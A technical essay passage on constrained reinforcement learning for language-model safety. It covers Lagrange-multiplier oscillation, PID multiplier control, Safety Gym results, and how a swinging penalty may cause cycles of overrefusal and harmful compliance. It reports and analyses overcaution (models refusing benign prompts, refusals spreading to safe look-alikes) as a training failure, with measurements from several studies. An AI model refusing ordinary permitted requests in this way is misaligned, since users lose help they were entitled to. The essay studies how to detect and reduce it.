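Curvature also matters when the penalty weight is fixed. With h = 0.5, fixing λ at its right value of 0.5 brings x smoothly to 1. With h = 0, the right value is 1, which makes the slope zero everywhere, so x stays where it starts. *ReLOAD* (Moskovitz, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2023) calls the belief that the right fixed weights solve a constrained problem the "scalarization fallacy". A fixed weight can safely replace the constraint only if something like a KL penalty supplies curvature.

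The problem that produces the outward spiral has no KL penalty, so the spiral can't show that standard training may fail to settle even with one. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence* uses it as evidence for that claim and proposes a predictive correction. Holding and Lestas (2017), in *Stability and instability in saddle point dynamics*, recover the classical result that strict curvature on one side is enough for convergence, as long as both sides move continuously rather than in steps. Training with a KL penalty can still fail to settle, but in the example this happens only when the multiplier step is too large or the reading is too old.

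### Noise, dimensions and inexact gradients

The example has one dimension, no noise and exact gradients. Noise is probably the most important omission, because it keeps restarting swings that would otherwise fade. If each cost reading in the original run has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.5, x keeps wandering around the limit with a standard deviation of about 0.18. Much of this movement has roughly the same 63-step rhythm as before. Noise is a bigger problem without friction. Holding and Lestas proved that in systems that can oscillate forever, even tiny random disturbances can make the variance grow without limit.

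A real policy can also move in a vast number of directions, each with its own curvature, and the least damped direction can keep oscillating long after the others have settled. The concavity applies to answer probabilities and doesn't carry over to the network's parameters, which the optimiser changes. The optimiser also estimates its gradients from samples and limits or rescales its steps. For these reasons, nobody can get a value of h from a language model to compare with α. The example helps predict which changes push a run towards oscillation, such as staler readings or a weaker KL penalty, but not where the threshold lies.

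### Converging on average

Many proofs that constrained training works show that the average over all rounds of training approaches the solution, which can happen even in a run that never settles. Moskovitz and colleagues distinguish this average-iterate convergence from last-iterate convergence, in which the current policy approaches the solution.

λ is a running total of past breaches, so as long as it stays above its floor, the average excess over T steps is exactly the net change in λ divided by αT. If λ stays within bounds, this goes to zero as T grows, whatever x does in the meantime. If λ hits its floor, the average excess can only be lower. In the run with α = 0.6, λ never goes much above 1, so after 1,000 steps the average of x is at most about 0.002 over the limit, even though x is still swinging between about 0.8 and 1.2.

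The condition that λ stays within bounds is essential. Gidel and colleagues showed that in the bilinear case the average converges when the two sides take turns updating and diverges when they update simultaneously.

Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024) call the underlying problem "error cancellations" in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*. If training alternates between policies that exceed the safety limit and policies that stay under it by the same amount, the standard measure of total violation is zero, even though half the policies are unsafe. They point out that driving too cautiously after a crash doesn't undo the crash. Their stricter measure counts only the breaches. In their experiments, violation by this measure kept growing in proportion to training time with the standard method, but not with their own.

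For robots and vehicles, much of the concern is harm during training. A language model's training answers usually don't reach users, so the last iterate, which is normally the model the developer deploys, matters more. If training stops while the run is still oscillating, that model may be too permissive or too cautious, depending on when it stops. Moskovitz and colleagues trained a simulated walker under a limit on its height. Learning looked stable when averaged over several runs, but individual runs swung between walking normally and lying on the ground, and often ended at one of these extremes.

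It's hard to deploy the average instead. The average in the proofs is usually a mixture, which keeps every past policy and picks one at random for each use. A mixture of permissive and overcautious models can meet a limit on average cost, but each user still gets one or the other. Averaging the parameters would produce a single model, but it wouldn't behave like the average of the original networks, and Moskovitz and colleagues report that parameter averaging is ineffective for deep networks. A more practical option is to save copies of the model during training, test them and release one that sits close to the limit. That works only if training passes through a good policy as it moves from one side of the limit to the other.

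Another approach is to add enough curvature for the last iterate to settle. In *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023) gave the policy a bonus for keeping its choices random, which acts much like a KL penalty, and added a term in λ² that pulls the multiplier slightly towards zero at every update. They proved that the policy itself then converges, even though policy and multiplier update together with the same step size. Müller and colleagues extended the result to several constraints and to settings that the learner has to explore.

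Letting λ leak introduces a small bias. Suppose λ in the original example loses 1 percent of its value at each update. About a fifth of the swing now survives each cycle, down from 27 percent, but x settles at 1.05 instead of 1, because only a continued violation of the limit can replace what λ loses. Ding and colleagues address this by training against a slightly stricter limit, so that the policy settles on the safe side of the real one.

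## From a swinging penalty to overrefusal and underrefusal

A run whose average cost swings around the limit doesn't necessarily swing between needless refusals and harmful answers. The cost could rise and fall because answers to dangerous questions become more or less detailed, while safe questions get good answers throughout. The claim that oscillation produces both faults in turn rests on four premises:

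1. Refusing is an easy way for the policy to lower its measured cost.
2. Refusals learned under a heavy penalty spread to safe prompts that resemble harmful ones.
3. When the penalty falls, the reward for helpfulness undoes those refusals about as fast as the policy learned them.
4. The run lasts long enough, with little enough damping, for a full cycle.

A small calculation shows how λ could control both faults. With the invented scores used earlier for the house question, refusing scores higher than answering once λ passes 0.43. Suppose that a helpful answer to the balloon question has a reward of 3 and a cost of −2, and that a refusal again has a reward of 0 and a cost of −3. The answer is then worth 3 + 2λ and the refusal 3λ, so refusing scores higher once λ passes 3. The best policy therefore answers both questions when λ is below 0.43, correctly refuses only the house question when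 λ is between 0.43 and 3, and refuses both when λ is above 3.

So λ can swing quite a lot without causing a refusal cycle, as long as it stays inside the band. The band's width depends on the cost model. If the balloon answer scored −3, the same as the refusal, no value of λ would make refusing it worthwhile. Overrefusal could then arise only if refusals spread from other prompts.

### Refusing as the easy way to be safe

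A model rewarded only for safety can end up refusing almost all risky requests and many others. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes reinforcement learning on Qwen3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba, with a reward from a classifier that judges whether answers are safe. The model became almost perfectly safe, but only by refusing extremely often. A second run, which also penalised excessive refusals, avoided this problem and still raised the model's safety score from about 60 to over 97.

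Constrained training can move towards optimizing for safety alone as λ rises. At λ = 10, helpfulness makes up only 9 percent of the training signal under Safe RLHF's weighting.

Stock refusals are also easy to learn. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (Zhang, Abdullah et al., 2026) fine-tuned Llama-3-8B to respond to harmful prompts with a fixed refusal, a fixed but unrelated sentence, or a safe answer written for each prompt. The model learned the refusal much as it learned the unrelated sentence, reproducing both almost perfectly within about 100 steps, even on harmful prompts outside the training set.

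In that experiment, though, the training data supplied the refusal. Reinforcement learning can reinforce only answers that the policy samples, and Llama-3-8B initially gave the fixed refusal a much lower probability than the tailored answers (a loss of 6.74, against 1.23). Refusing is therefore easy to learn mainly for a policy that already refuses some of the time, as many chat models do. For example, half of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answers to 1,000 harmful instructions began with "I cannot provide information".

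Liang, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors*, trained Llama-3.1-8B with several methods, including Safe RLHF, and then asked the finished models benign factual questions. The Safe RLHF model refused 21.2 percent of them. A model trained with a form of direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from ranked pairs of answers without a separate reward model, refused 6.5 percent. Liang and colleagues suspect that reinforcement learning over-optimised for harmlessness. But Reward Soup, another reinforcement learning method, refused 18.9 percent, and it has no multiplier. It trains separate models for helpfulness and harmlessness and averages their parameters. Most of the gap between Safe RLHF and DPO in this comparison can therefore be explained without a swinging penalty.

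Developers can also make refusing a poor way to earn reward. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes how OpenAI scores an answer's helpfulness and safety from 0 to 1 each and multiplies the scores. Even a perfectly safe refusal earns almost no reward if it offers nothing useful, so a policy does better by offering a safe alternative. If training instead subtracts λ times the cost from the reward, a large enough λ favors the answer with the lowest cost, however unhelpful it is.

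Another safeguard is to train on harmful and harmless prompts together. *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025) rewards safety on harmful prompts and task completion on harmless ones, some of which are ambiguous. Kim and Kumar (2026), in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, also mix the two to stop the policy from collapsing into strict refusals. Constrained training can use the same mix, so the first premise is strongest for runs in which harmful prompts dominate.

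### How researchers measure overrefusal

The Qwen model that refused so much scored only slightly lower on a general chat benchmark, and its results in mathematics, science and coding barely changed. Standard benchmarks can therefore miss overrefusal almost entirely. Researchers test for it with prompts that seem dangerous but aren't. XSTest established this approach in 2023 with hand-written prompts. OR-Bench followed in 2024 with 80,000 automatically generated prompts in ten categories, including a harder subset called OR-Bench-Hard. OR-Bench also includes toxic prompts, so that a model can't score well by complying with everything.

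Researchers still use both tests, usually alongside others. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) adds school mathematics problems and database queries to test whether refusal has spread beyond look-alike prompts.

Results also depend on what counts as a refusal. Xue and colleagues searched for stock phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot", which misses refusals worded differently. Kim and Kim used a large language model as a judge to separate real compliance from partial refusals and overcautious answers. Its verdicts agreed well with human ones (Cohen's kappa was 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement).

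Neither method detects a change in the model until the change alters its answer. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* adds up the probability that the model gives to a set of typical refusals. This total can reveal a drift before the model refuses anything, so it is useful for finding cycles during training.

### How refusal spreads to safe prompts

Harmful prompts contain much harmless wording, and training can teach a model to refuse that wording too. Xue and colleagues call such cues refusal triggers. To isolate the triggers, they had GPT-4o remove the harmful part of each training prompt and keep the rest. For example, a request to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents became a request to open one legally.

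A version of Llama 3 without its safety training refused 3.63 percent of these sanitised prompts. After fine-tuning on refusals alone, it refused every prompt. When the team added harmless instructions and gave the refusals only a fifth of the weight, the model refused 71.37 percent. Under that mix, rewording the prompts and dropping several of their details lowered the figure to 45.38 percent. The model therefore refused more of the sanitised prompts when refusals had more weight in training and when the prompts were closer to the training prompts. If the same holds in constrained training, a high λ should produce more overrefusal, mostly on prompts close to the harmful ones.

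Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, trace the spread to individual updates. For a safe look-alike prompt, define the refusal margin as

m = log probability of a refusal − log probability of a helpful answer

Let g be the gradient of the loss on harmful prompts, where the target is a refusal. Let g_refuse and g_help be the gradients that the look-alike prompt would produce with a refusal or a helpful answer as its target. An update of size η on the harmful prompts then changes the margin by approximately

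η × (g_refuse · g − g_help · g)

The dot products measure how much two gradients point the same way. The margin grows if the gradient for refusing harmful prompts is more similar to the gradient for refusing the look-alike than to the gradient for answering it. Chen and colleagues found this pattern in Llama-2-7B-Chat. Clearly harmless prompts had gradients much less similar to those of harmful prompts.

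*Discern Truth from Falsehood* tracked the same coupling over a fine-tuning run. The model's probability of refusing a toxic prompt rose and fell with its probability of refusing a harmless question about eliminating jobs at a company. Its probability of refusing even a question about how hurricanes form reached about 10 percent in the early and middle phases of training.

How far refusal spreads also depends on its wording. When Kim and Kim removed the stock refusal phrases from the training answers and left only the reasons for not helping, Llama-3.1-8B's compliance with XSTest's safe prompts rose from 39 to 71 percent. Compliance with harmful prompts stayed at 2 percent on one test and rose from 2 to 6 percent on another. A cost model scores how harmful an answer is, so training with one may do little to favor explanations over stock phrases.

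Most of these results come from supervised fine-tuning. Refusal spread less widely when Xue and colleagues used reinforcement learning with a rule-based reward that checked for harmful answers. Refusals on OR-Bench-Hard still rose from 16.83 to 98.48 percent, but the model refused none of the mathematics problems, compared with 95.75 percent after supervised fine-tuning.

Better training data narrowed the spread further. Using harmless prompts built from the refusal triggers, instead of ordinary instructions, cut refusals on OR-Bench-Hard to 57.09 percent in the reinforcement learning run. It also made the model less safe, as the share of prompts in one harmful set that got past its refusals rose from 0.3 to 9.7 percent. The second premise is therefore well supported for harmless prompts that closely resemble harmful ones, but training on the right safe prompts can weaken it considerably.

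### How fast refusals come undone

Learned refusals can disappear quickly. After Zhang and colleagues used DPO to train Mistral-7B for safety, only 0.06 percent of its answers to a set of harmful prompts were harmful. Further fine-tuning on ordinary instructions raised that to 75.4 percent. When the safety training used more natural, helpful safe answers, the figure after the same fine-tuning was still 71.28 percent. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) reports that models trained to refuse certain questions recovered the suppressed answers almost completely within a few steps of further training.

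*Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024) calls this tendency elasticity, meaning that a small amount of data can return an aligned model close to its earlier state. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) summarises the experiments, in which training a model away from alignment produced a lower loss than training it towards alignment. Models with more alignment training also lost their alignment faster.

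Reinforcement learning can also reverse refusals quickly. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, rewarded compliance with one disguised type of harmful request, and harmful answers rose from 8 to 82 percent in 60 steps. A constrained policy is in roughly the same situation when λ is near zero. Zhang and colleagues' model took about 100 steps to learn a fixed refusal, which is the same order of magnitude, but the methods and step sizes differ too much for a real comparison. A real comparison would require one run in which the penalty rises and falls while the other settings stay constant.

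These experiments also concern refusals of harmful prompts, whereas overrefusal ends only when refusals of safe prompts fade. Chen and colleagues' formula gives some reason to expect both kinds of refusal to fade together. To a first approximation, reversing the update on harmful prompts also reverses its effect on the margin for safe prompts that resemble them. The helpfulness reward also favours answering safe prompts directly.

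A policy that almost always refuses has few helpful answers to learn from. If it refuses a prompt 99 percent of the time and samples eight answers, the chance that at least one isn't a refusal is only about 8 percent. For a policy with two possible answers, the expected gradient is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability of refusing. If the reward advantage for answering stays constant, lowering p to 50 percent takes about eight times as many updates from 99 percent as from 90 percent, and about 76 times as many from 99.9 percent as from 90 percent. A KL penalty helps mainly by keeping p from getting that high.

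So the third premise is plausible when refusals are partial. After a long period under a heavy penalty, the policy may unlearn refusals much more slowly than it learned them.

### If refusals fade more slowly than they form

Under the plain multiplier rule, λ returns to its starting value only once the shortfalls below the limit have cancelled the earlier excesses above it. If the shortfalls are smaller than the excesses, λ falls more slowly than it rose, and the run spends more of the cycle below the limit than above it. Suppose the policy exceeds the limit by an average of 2 for 50 updates, and its refusals then keep the cost below the limit by an average of 0.5. λ takes 200 updates to come back down, so the run spends four-fifths of the cycle on the cautious side.

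If the refusals continue even after that, λ reaches zero and stops falling. Only the reward and the KL penalty can then restore helpful answers. A policy that has almost stopped sampling such answers may keep refusing safe requests until training ends, even though the safety penalty is zero. Under Safe RLHF's logarithmic rule, λ would keep shrinking without reaching zero.

The opposite imbalance is also possible. If the model loses refusals of harmful prompts faster than it learns them, as the work on elasticity suggests, the cautious spells should be short and the violations long. Refusals of harmful prompts could also fade quickly while refusals of safe ones persist. The cost would then rise above the limit and push λ back up before the overrefusal had cleared. The model would refuse safe prompts and comply with harmful ones during the same period, and each new rise in λ could add to the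 remaining overrefusal.

### Enough time and little enough damping

Whether a run is long enough for λ to complete a cycle depends partly on the range λ moves in. Using the earlier figures for Safe RLHF's rule, λ takes about 40 updates to go from 1 to 5 and back, but about 450 to go from 0.1 to 1 and back. A run of 300 updates could therefore contain several cycles in the higher range but no full cycle in the lower one.

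Damping is harder to judge. Kim and Kumar weighted the KL penalty at 0.001, with rewards ranging from roughly 0 to 1. For a choice between two answers, this guarantees a curvature of only 0.004. Their method has no multiplier, so this doesn't show that it would oscillate, but in a constrained run with similar settings, the KL penalty wouldn't guarantee much damping.

A falling learning rate can interrupt the cycle. In the worked example, when the swings are weakly damped, the length of a cycle is roughly proportional to 1/√η, where η is the policy's step size, so cutting η to a quarter doubles the length. A schedule that takes η almost to zero by the end of training would stretch the last cycle and then freeze the policy partway through it. The cost curve would flatten, which could look like convergence.

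### What the training logs should show

A finished model that refuses too much doesn't reveal how it came to do so. Lambert warns against blaming such behaviour on the training method alone, since the developers' guidelines for the data also set the intended balance. Testing the argument takes records from during training:

| Prediction | Log that would test it | Result that would count against it |
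|---|---|---|
| Average cost and λ are about a quarter of a cycle apart | Both values at every update | They peak together |
| Overrefusal is worst after λ has peaked | λ, and the refusal rate on a fixed set of safe look-alike prompts every few updates | Refusals peak with λ or before it, or don't follow it |
| Two checkpoints with the same λ can have opposite faults | Both error rates for saved checkpoints on either side of a λ peak | Equal λ goes with similar behaviour |
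| The stopping step decides which fault the released model has | Both error rates for all checkpoints from the last cycle | The balance of errors stays the same throughout |
| A short run shows one overshoot, not a cycle | The same run continued for several times its length, with constant settings | The longer run settles after that overshoot |

The quarter-cycle gap between the cost and λ is the easiest prediction to check and the least informative. It follows from the update rule whenever the cost moves in a regular wave and λ stays above its floor. The logarithmic rule produces much the same pattern, because λ still peaks as the cost falls back to the limit. Finding the gap would confirm that λ is accumulating past breaches but wouldn't show that refusals rise and fall with λ.

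The timing of overrefusal is stronger evidence about its cause. When λ peaks, it is still above the value that would hold the policy at the limit, so the policy keeps becoming more cautious. In the worked example, compliance reached its lowest point 13 steps, or about a fifth of a cycle, after λ peaked. If refusals faded slowly, that low point would come even later. If overrefusal instead climbed steadily while λ rose and fell, the cause would probably be the cost model or the data.

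Comparing checkpoints with equal λ distinguishes lag from an ordinary trade-off between helpfulness and safety. Two such checkpoints would behave alike if behaviour depended only on the current penalty, but with lag, their behaviour also depends on whether λ was rising or falling. In the earlier invented eight-update run, λ was 0.7 both after a reading 2 above the limit and after one 2 below it. The later checkpoint's extra training could also change its behaviour, so a convincing test needs several pairs from successive cycles.

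If the stopping step matters, continuing a run for another half cycle should turn an overcautious model into a permissive one, or the reverse. If the run is repeated with different random seeds, models that stop at the same update should differ in which fault they have once their cycles drift out of step. Error rates should be logged separately for each seed, since averaging hid the swings in Moskovitz and colleagues' walker.

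In short runs, the starting model should determine whether the first overshoot ends in overcaution or harmful answers. A model trained only for helpfulness starts above the limit, so λ builds up and the policy overshoots into overcaution. A model that already refuses a lot starts below the limit, so λ falls or stays at zero. If the policy later crosses the limit, it overshoots into harmful answers. Starting the same training from both kinds of model would test this without waiting for a full cycle.

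All these tests need a control run with λ fixed near its average. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* recorded refusal probabilities rising and falling in ordinary fine-tuning, without a multiplier. If refusals swing just as much when λ is constant, the multiplier isn't causing the swings.

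## How proportional and derivative terms damp the swings

Under the ordinary update rule, the multiplier λ depends only on the sum of past breaches, so a policy whose cost is 3 over the limit gets the same penalty as one whose cost is 3 under it if their sums match. PID control, a widely used technique in control engineering, also accounts for how far the cost is from the limit now and how fast it is changing. Stooke and colleagues applied it to safe reinforcement learning in 2020 and, as far as they knew, were the first to update a learned multiplier this way.

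### Three terms

A PID controller sets the penalty as

λ = K_P × (cost − limit) + K_I × (running sum of cost − limit) + K_D × (latest change in cost)

The constants K_P, K_I and K_D, called gains, set the strength of the proportional, integral and derivative terms. When K_P and K_D are zero, λ is K_I times the running sum, which is the ordinary update rule with a step size of K_I. Ordinary training is therefore integral control alone.

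The next table uses the same invented eight-update run that illustrated the lag earlier. The gains are K_P = 0.2, K_I = 0.1 and K_D = 0.2. The derivative term counts only rises in cost, and the cost was at the limit just before the first update.

| Update | Cost minus limit | Integral part (the ordinary λ) | Proportional part | Derivative part | PID λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.5 |
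| 2 | +3 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 1.8 |
| 3 | +2 | 1.2 | 0.4 | 0 | 1.6 |
| 4 | 0 | 1.2 | 0 | 0 | 1.2 |
| 5 | −1 | 1.1 | −0.2 | 0 | 0.9 |
| 6 | −2 | 0.9 | −0.4 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 7 | −2 | 0.7 | −0.4 | 0 | 0.3 |
| 8 | −2 | 0.5 | −0.4 | 0 | 0.1 |

The PID penalty peaks at update 2, together with the cost, and it starts to fall while the policy is still over the limit. The ordinary λ keeps rising until update 3 and doesn't start to fall until update 5. (The costs in the table are the same for both rules. A real policy would respond to the different penalties, so its costs would differ too.)

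The integral term can't be dropped. At the solution, the cost equals the limit and has stopped changing, so the proportional and derivative terms are both zero. Only the integral term's running sum can then supply the λ that keeps the policy there.

A proportional term would matter most where the running sum responds slowly. Safe RLHF's logarithmic rule has no such term, and under a constant constraint violation of 1 it takes about 225 updates to raise λ from 0.1 to 1. A proportional gain of 1 would add 1 to λ at the first update.

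### The algorithm

Stooke and colleagues start with the running sum I and the stored previous cost both at zero. Each round of training then goes through these steps:

1. Run the current policy and estimate its average cost, J.
2. Compute the error: Δ = J − limit.
3. Compute the rise in cost: ∂ = max(0, J − previous J).
4. Update the running sum: I = max(0, I + Δ).
5. Set the penalty: λ = max(0, K_P × Δ + K_I × I + K_D × ∂).
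6. Store J for the next round.
7. Update the policy along (reward gradient − λ × cost gradient) / (1 + λ).

Step 3 makes the derivative one-sided, so a rising cost adds to the penalty but a falling cost doesn't reduce it. With a two-sided derivative, a policy that was quickly becoming safer would get a lighter penalty, which would slow its return to the limit.

Step 4 keeps the ordinary rule's floor at zero, and step 5 adds a second floor because the proportional term can be negative. Step 5 also recomputes λ from scratch each time. Only the integral I accumulates over the run, so λ can drop as soon as the cost falls, even if I is still large.

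Dividing by 1 + λ in step 7 keeps the size of the policy's updates steady. Without it, the cost part of the gradient would be nine times as large at λ = 9 as at λ = 1, and steps that big can destabilise learning. Safe RLHF also divides by 1 + λ. Stooke and colleagues applied the same division to the ordinary rule in their comparisons, so it can't explain the advantage they found for PID.

Because λ could now move quickly, Stooke and colleagues also trained separate critics (networks that predict future results) for reward and cost, which stay valid at any λ. Earlier constrained methods trained a single critic on reward and penalty combined, and its predictions go out of date whenever λ changes.

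### Why the proportional term acts as friction

In the earlier worked example, a single number x measures how readily the policy complies with risky requests. The limit is x = 1 and the right penalty is λ = 0.5. Starting from x = 2 and λ = 0, the ordinary rule pushed x down to 0.48 before x rose again, and the swings shrank to 27 percent of their size with each cycle.

Now add a proportional term with gain K. Whenever x moves by v, λ changes by an extra K × v, on top of what the running sum adds. The equation of motion becomes

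change in v = −η(h + K) × v − ηα × (x − 1)

The spring term is the same as before, but the friction has grown from h to h + K. The oscillation stops when α is at most η(h + K)²/4. With η and α both at 0.1, h + K must be at least 2, so if h is 0.5, K must be at least 1.5. At K = 1.5 the system is critically damped, which means it has the least friction that prevents oscillation.

| K | Lowest x | What happens |
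|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.48 | Oscillates, with 27% of the swing left after each cycle |
| 0.5 | 0.78 | Oscillates, with 4% left after each cycle |
| 1.5 | 0.97 | Dips below the limit once and settles |
| 4 | Stays above 1 | Is still 0.03 over the limit after 30 steps |

At K = 1.5, the dip below the limit shrinks from about 0.52 to about 0.03. x still reaches the limit at step 18, about when it did under the ordinary rule, but it is then falling by less than 0.01 per step instead of 0.07. The penalty at that step is about 0.58, close to the right value, whereas under the ordinary rule it had grown to almost 1.2. The penalty is heaviest at the start, when the policy is furthest over the limit, and eases as x falls.

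Too much damping slows the final approach to the limit. At K = 4, the proportional term quickly brings x close to the limit, but the remaining breaches are small, so the running sum climbs very slowly to its correct value. If training stops before the sum gets there, the model is still slightly over the limit.

The proportional term also can't remove the excess harm that occurs while the running sum builds up to the right penalty. If the policy starts at the limit with λ = 0, the sum must eventually supply a λ of 0.5. It grows by 0.1 per unit of excess, so the excesses minus the shortfalls must add up to 5 for any K. Under the ordinary rule, the excesses alone came to about 10 because the run repeatedly crossed the limit. With K = 1.5 they come to 5, and a higher K can't reduce them further, but starting the sum nearer its final value would.

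Stooke and colleagues show that, in a policy with many parameters, the proportional term damps movement only along the direction that changes the cost. Platt and Barr's penalty on the squared violation has almost the same effect, but it adds a term that depends on the constraint's curvature and can reduce the damping. The penalty also has to be added to the policy's objective, while the proportional term only changes the calculation of λ.

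Late readings limit how much damping the proportional term can add. With cost readings five updates late, the ordinary rule made each swing in the example 23 percent larger than the last. With K = 1.5, each swing instead shrinks to about 11 percent of its size after one cycle. But at K = 3 the swings grow again and come faster, about every 21 steps, because the controller reacts strongly to where the policy was five updates ago. A run with stale cost estimates therefore needs either fresher data or a lower proportional gain than the simple formula suggests.

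### Acting before the breach

While a policy is under the limit, the proportional term is negative and the running sum may be zero, so a controller with only these two terms may apply no penalty. A derivative term responds to rising cost, so it can add a penalty before the policy breaks the limit. Suppose the limit is 25, the running sum is zero, and the cost has just risen from 15 to 20. With K_P = 0.1 and K_D = 0.2, the proportional term is −0.5 and the derivative term is +1, so λ is 0.5.

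Stooke and colleagues tested this on a simulated robot whose cost overshot the limit as it learned to earn reward. Adding a derivative term removed the overshoot, whether the controller used integral control alone or also had a proportional term. The cost also approached the limit more slowly, which would give people monitoring a system more time to intervene. In two other tasks they loosened the limit after 5 million steps of training, from 10 to 35 in one and from 50 to 100 in the other. The derivative term made the cost rise more gradually towards the new limit and overshoot it less.

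Their mathematical analysis is less favourable to the derivative term, which weakens both the friction and the spring, as adding weight to a mass on a spring makes it slower to start and stop. The term also adds a force that depends on the curvature of the cost, and they warn that this may make training unstable. In the worked example, a one-sided derivative term acts like a smaller policy step size while x is rising. If the policy starts at the limit with no penalty, a derivative gain of 5 lowers the first peak only from 1.38 to 1.32, while a proportional gain of 1.5 lowers it to 1.19. The derivative term has little effect here because λ directly sets the speed at which the policy moves. It might help more in training that has more momentum of its own.

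Derivative control is also the most sensitive to noise, since the difference between two noisy readings is noisier than either. Stooke and colleagues therefore compared costs 15 updates apart and used moving averages. Both changes somewhat weaken the derivative term's early response to rising costs.

### The Safety Gym experiments

Most of the evidence for PID multipliers comes from Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks. The robot moves around an open floor, earning reward for reaching goals or pressing buttons and incurring a cost when it touches hazards, which often lie in its way. An episode lasts 1,000 steps, and the limit applies to the episode's total cost. Stooke and colleagues used four tasks:

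| Task | Robot | Cost limit |
|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | A simple point-like robot | 25 |
| CarButton1 | A wheeled robot | 50 |
| DoggoGoal2 | A four-legged robot with 12 joints | 50 |
| DoggoButton1 | The same four-legged robot | 200 (also 50, 100 and 150) |

In DoggoButton1, integral control with K_I = 0.01 made the cost oscillate at all four cost limits. Adding a proportional term with K_P = 1 damped the oscillations while the robot still earned good rewards. A robot trained for reward alone exceeded all four limits by a wide margin, so the limits did constrain the robot's behavior.

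A broader test on DoggoGoal2 used proportional gains (K_P) of 0, 0.25 and 1 and varied the integral gain (K_I) over several orders of magnitude. With K_P at 0.25 or 1, most oscillations shrank to the level of the noise when K_I was above 0.0001. Rewards stayed fairly high as long as K_I was below 0.1. A developer could therefore set K_I wrong by a factor of a hundred and still get a decent run.

The team measured harm during training by adding up the excess over the limit at every update, counting updates under the limit as zero. A proportional term reduced this total in all four tasks for any K_I below 0.1. Each result was an average of only four runs, but the effect held across very different robots.

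At high K_I, integral control alone stopped the swings in cost, but the robot earned less reward. A comparison of K_I = 0.1 and K_I = 0.001 in DoggoButton1 showed why. With K_I = 0.1, the weight on cost swung between almost 0 and almost 100 percent over the first 500 updates, and an update with nearly all the weight on cost teaches the robot almost nothing about its task. With K_I = 0.001 and a proportional term, the weight stayed fairly steady, so the robot could learn from reward at every update. Because the penalty can swing widely even when the cost curve is smooth, judging a run requires looking at λ as well.

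### Momentum has the wrong sign

Momentum can make a multiplier's swings worse. Sohrabi and colleagues proved that it amounts to PI control (proportional and integral terms only) with a negative proportional gain. If the multiplier uses a step size of α and standard momentum of β, the matching gains are

K_I = α/(1 − β) and K_P = −αβ/(1 − β)²

where the proportional term acts on a moving average of the error. In the worked example, smoothing the cost readings with a weight of 90 percent on the past made each swing almost 50 percent larger than the last. That rule is the same as momentum of 0.9 with a step size of 0.01. By the formula, its integral gain is still 0.1, but it has picked up a proportional gain of −0.9, which works against friction of only 0.5.

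Negative momentum gives a positive proportional gain, as it should, but a small one. By the same formula, K_P is at most half of K_I for β between −1 and 0, but critical damping in the example needs a K_P fifteen times K_I.

Their own method, νPI, has a proportional gain that developers can set freely, and a moving average whose weight on the past, ν, they can also choose. The clearest test was the image classifiers from earlier, which could use at most 30 percent of the connections in certain layers:

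| Method | How far the layers ended from the 30% limit, in percentage points | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rule | 5.2 to 27.8 below | 84.1% |
| Momentum of 0.3 | 2.3 to 26.3 below | 82.5% |
| Momentum of −0.5 | 7.9 to 26.5 below | 83.6% |
| Resetting λ to zero once the limit is met | 0 below to 1.2 above | 85.3% |
| νPI with K_P = 8 | 1.7 below to 0.1 above | 86.2% |

This is overcaution in another setting, and the ordinary rule's overshoot reduced accuracy. νPI got every layer close to the limit with a single proportional gain. When the team raised the gain step by step with one limit for the whole network, the overshoot shrank at first, but at higher gains the models still broke the limit when training ended, as happens with K = 4 in the example.

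Resetting λ to zero did nearly as well here, but it depends on knowing exactly when the policy meets the limit. With noisy measurements, one lucky batch could erase a penalty that the policy still needs. Resets also caused trouble in a smaller experiment that fitted a simple classifier to iris flower measurements, because the right solution lay exactly on its limits. νPI was the only method tested that found the right multipliers there, even after the team tuned each method, and it needed a proportional gain of at least 1.

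### Noise goes straight into the penalty

A running sum averages out some of the noise in the cost readings, but a proportional term multiplies each error by K_P and adds the result directly to λ.

In the worked example, if each reading has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.5, λ varies with a standard deviation of about 0.2 under the ordinary rule and about 0.76 with K = 1.5, ignoring the floor at zero. The second figure is larger than the correct value of λ, which is 0.5. The policy's own variation doesn't increase, and even falls slightly from 0.18 to 0.15, because the policy moves too slowly to follow each change in λ. A policy that took larger steps would follow more of these changes.

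Sohrabi and colleagues ran into this problem when training a classifier on census data. The classifier had to predict the favourable outcome equally often for ten groups defined by race and gender. They updated the multipliers once per pass through the data and measured the constraints on the whole training set, so sampling error did not cause the noise. It presumably came from the classifier, which shifted with each small batch. Without a moving average, the proportional term amplified this noise and the multipliers became unstable. With a moving average that put 99 percent of the weight on past values, the multipliers settled faster than under the ordinary rule, and training accuracy was 92.4 percent instead of 89. Both methods ended with a largest violation of about 1.7 percentage points, so PI control did not improve the final fairness here.

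Averaging brings back some of the lag that the proportional term was meant to remove. In the worked example with K = 1.5, the trade-off looks like this:

| Weight on past readings in the proportional term | Noise this term adds to λ (standard deviation) | Swing left after one cycle |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 | None |
| 80% | 0.25 | 2% |
| 95% | 0.12 | 22% |
| No proportional term | 0 | 27% |

Moderate averaging removes most of the noise and keeps most of the damping. Heavy averaging makes the term almost useless, because it spans about 20 updates, a large part of a 63-step cycle. Stooke and colleagues also put 95 percent of the weight on the past, but their long runs lasted around 3,000 updates. If the swings in such a run take hundreds of updates, averaging over 20 weakens the damping only slightly. The right amount of averaging depends on the length of the cycle, which a developer usually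 learns only by watching a run oscillate.

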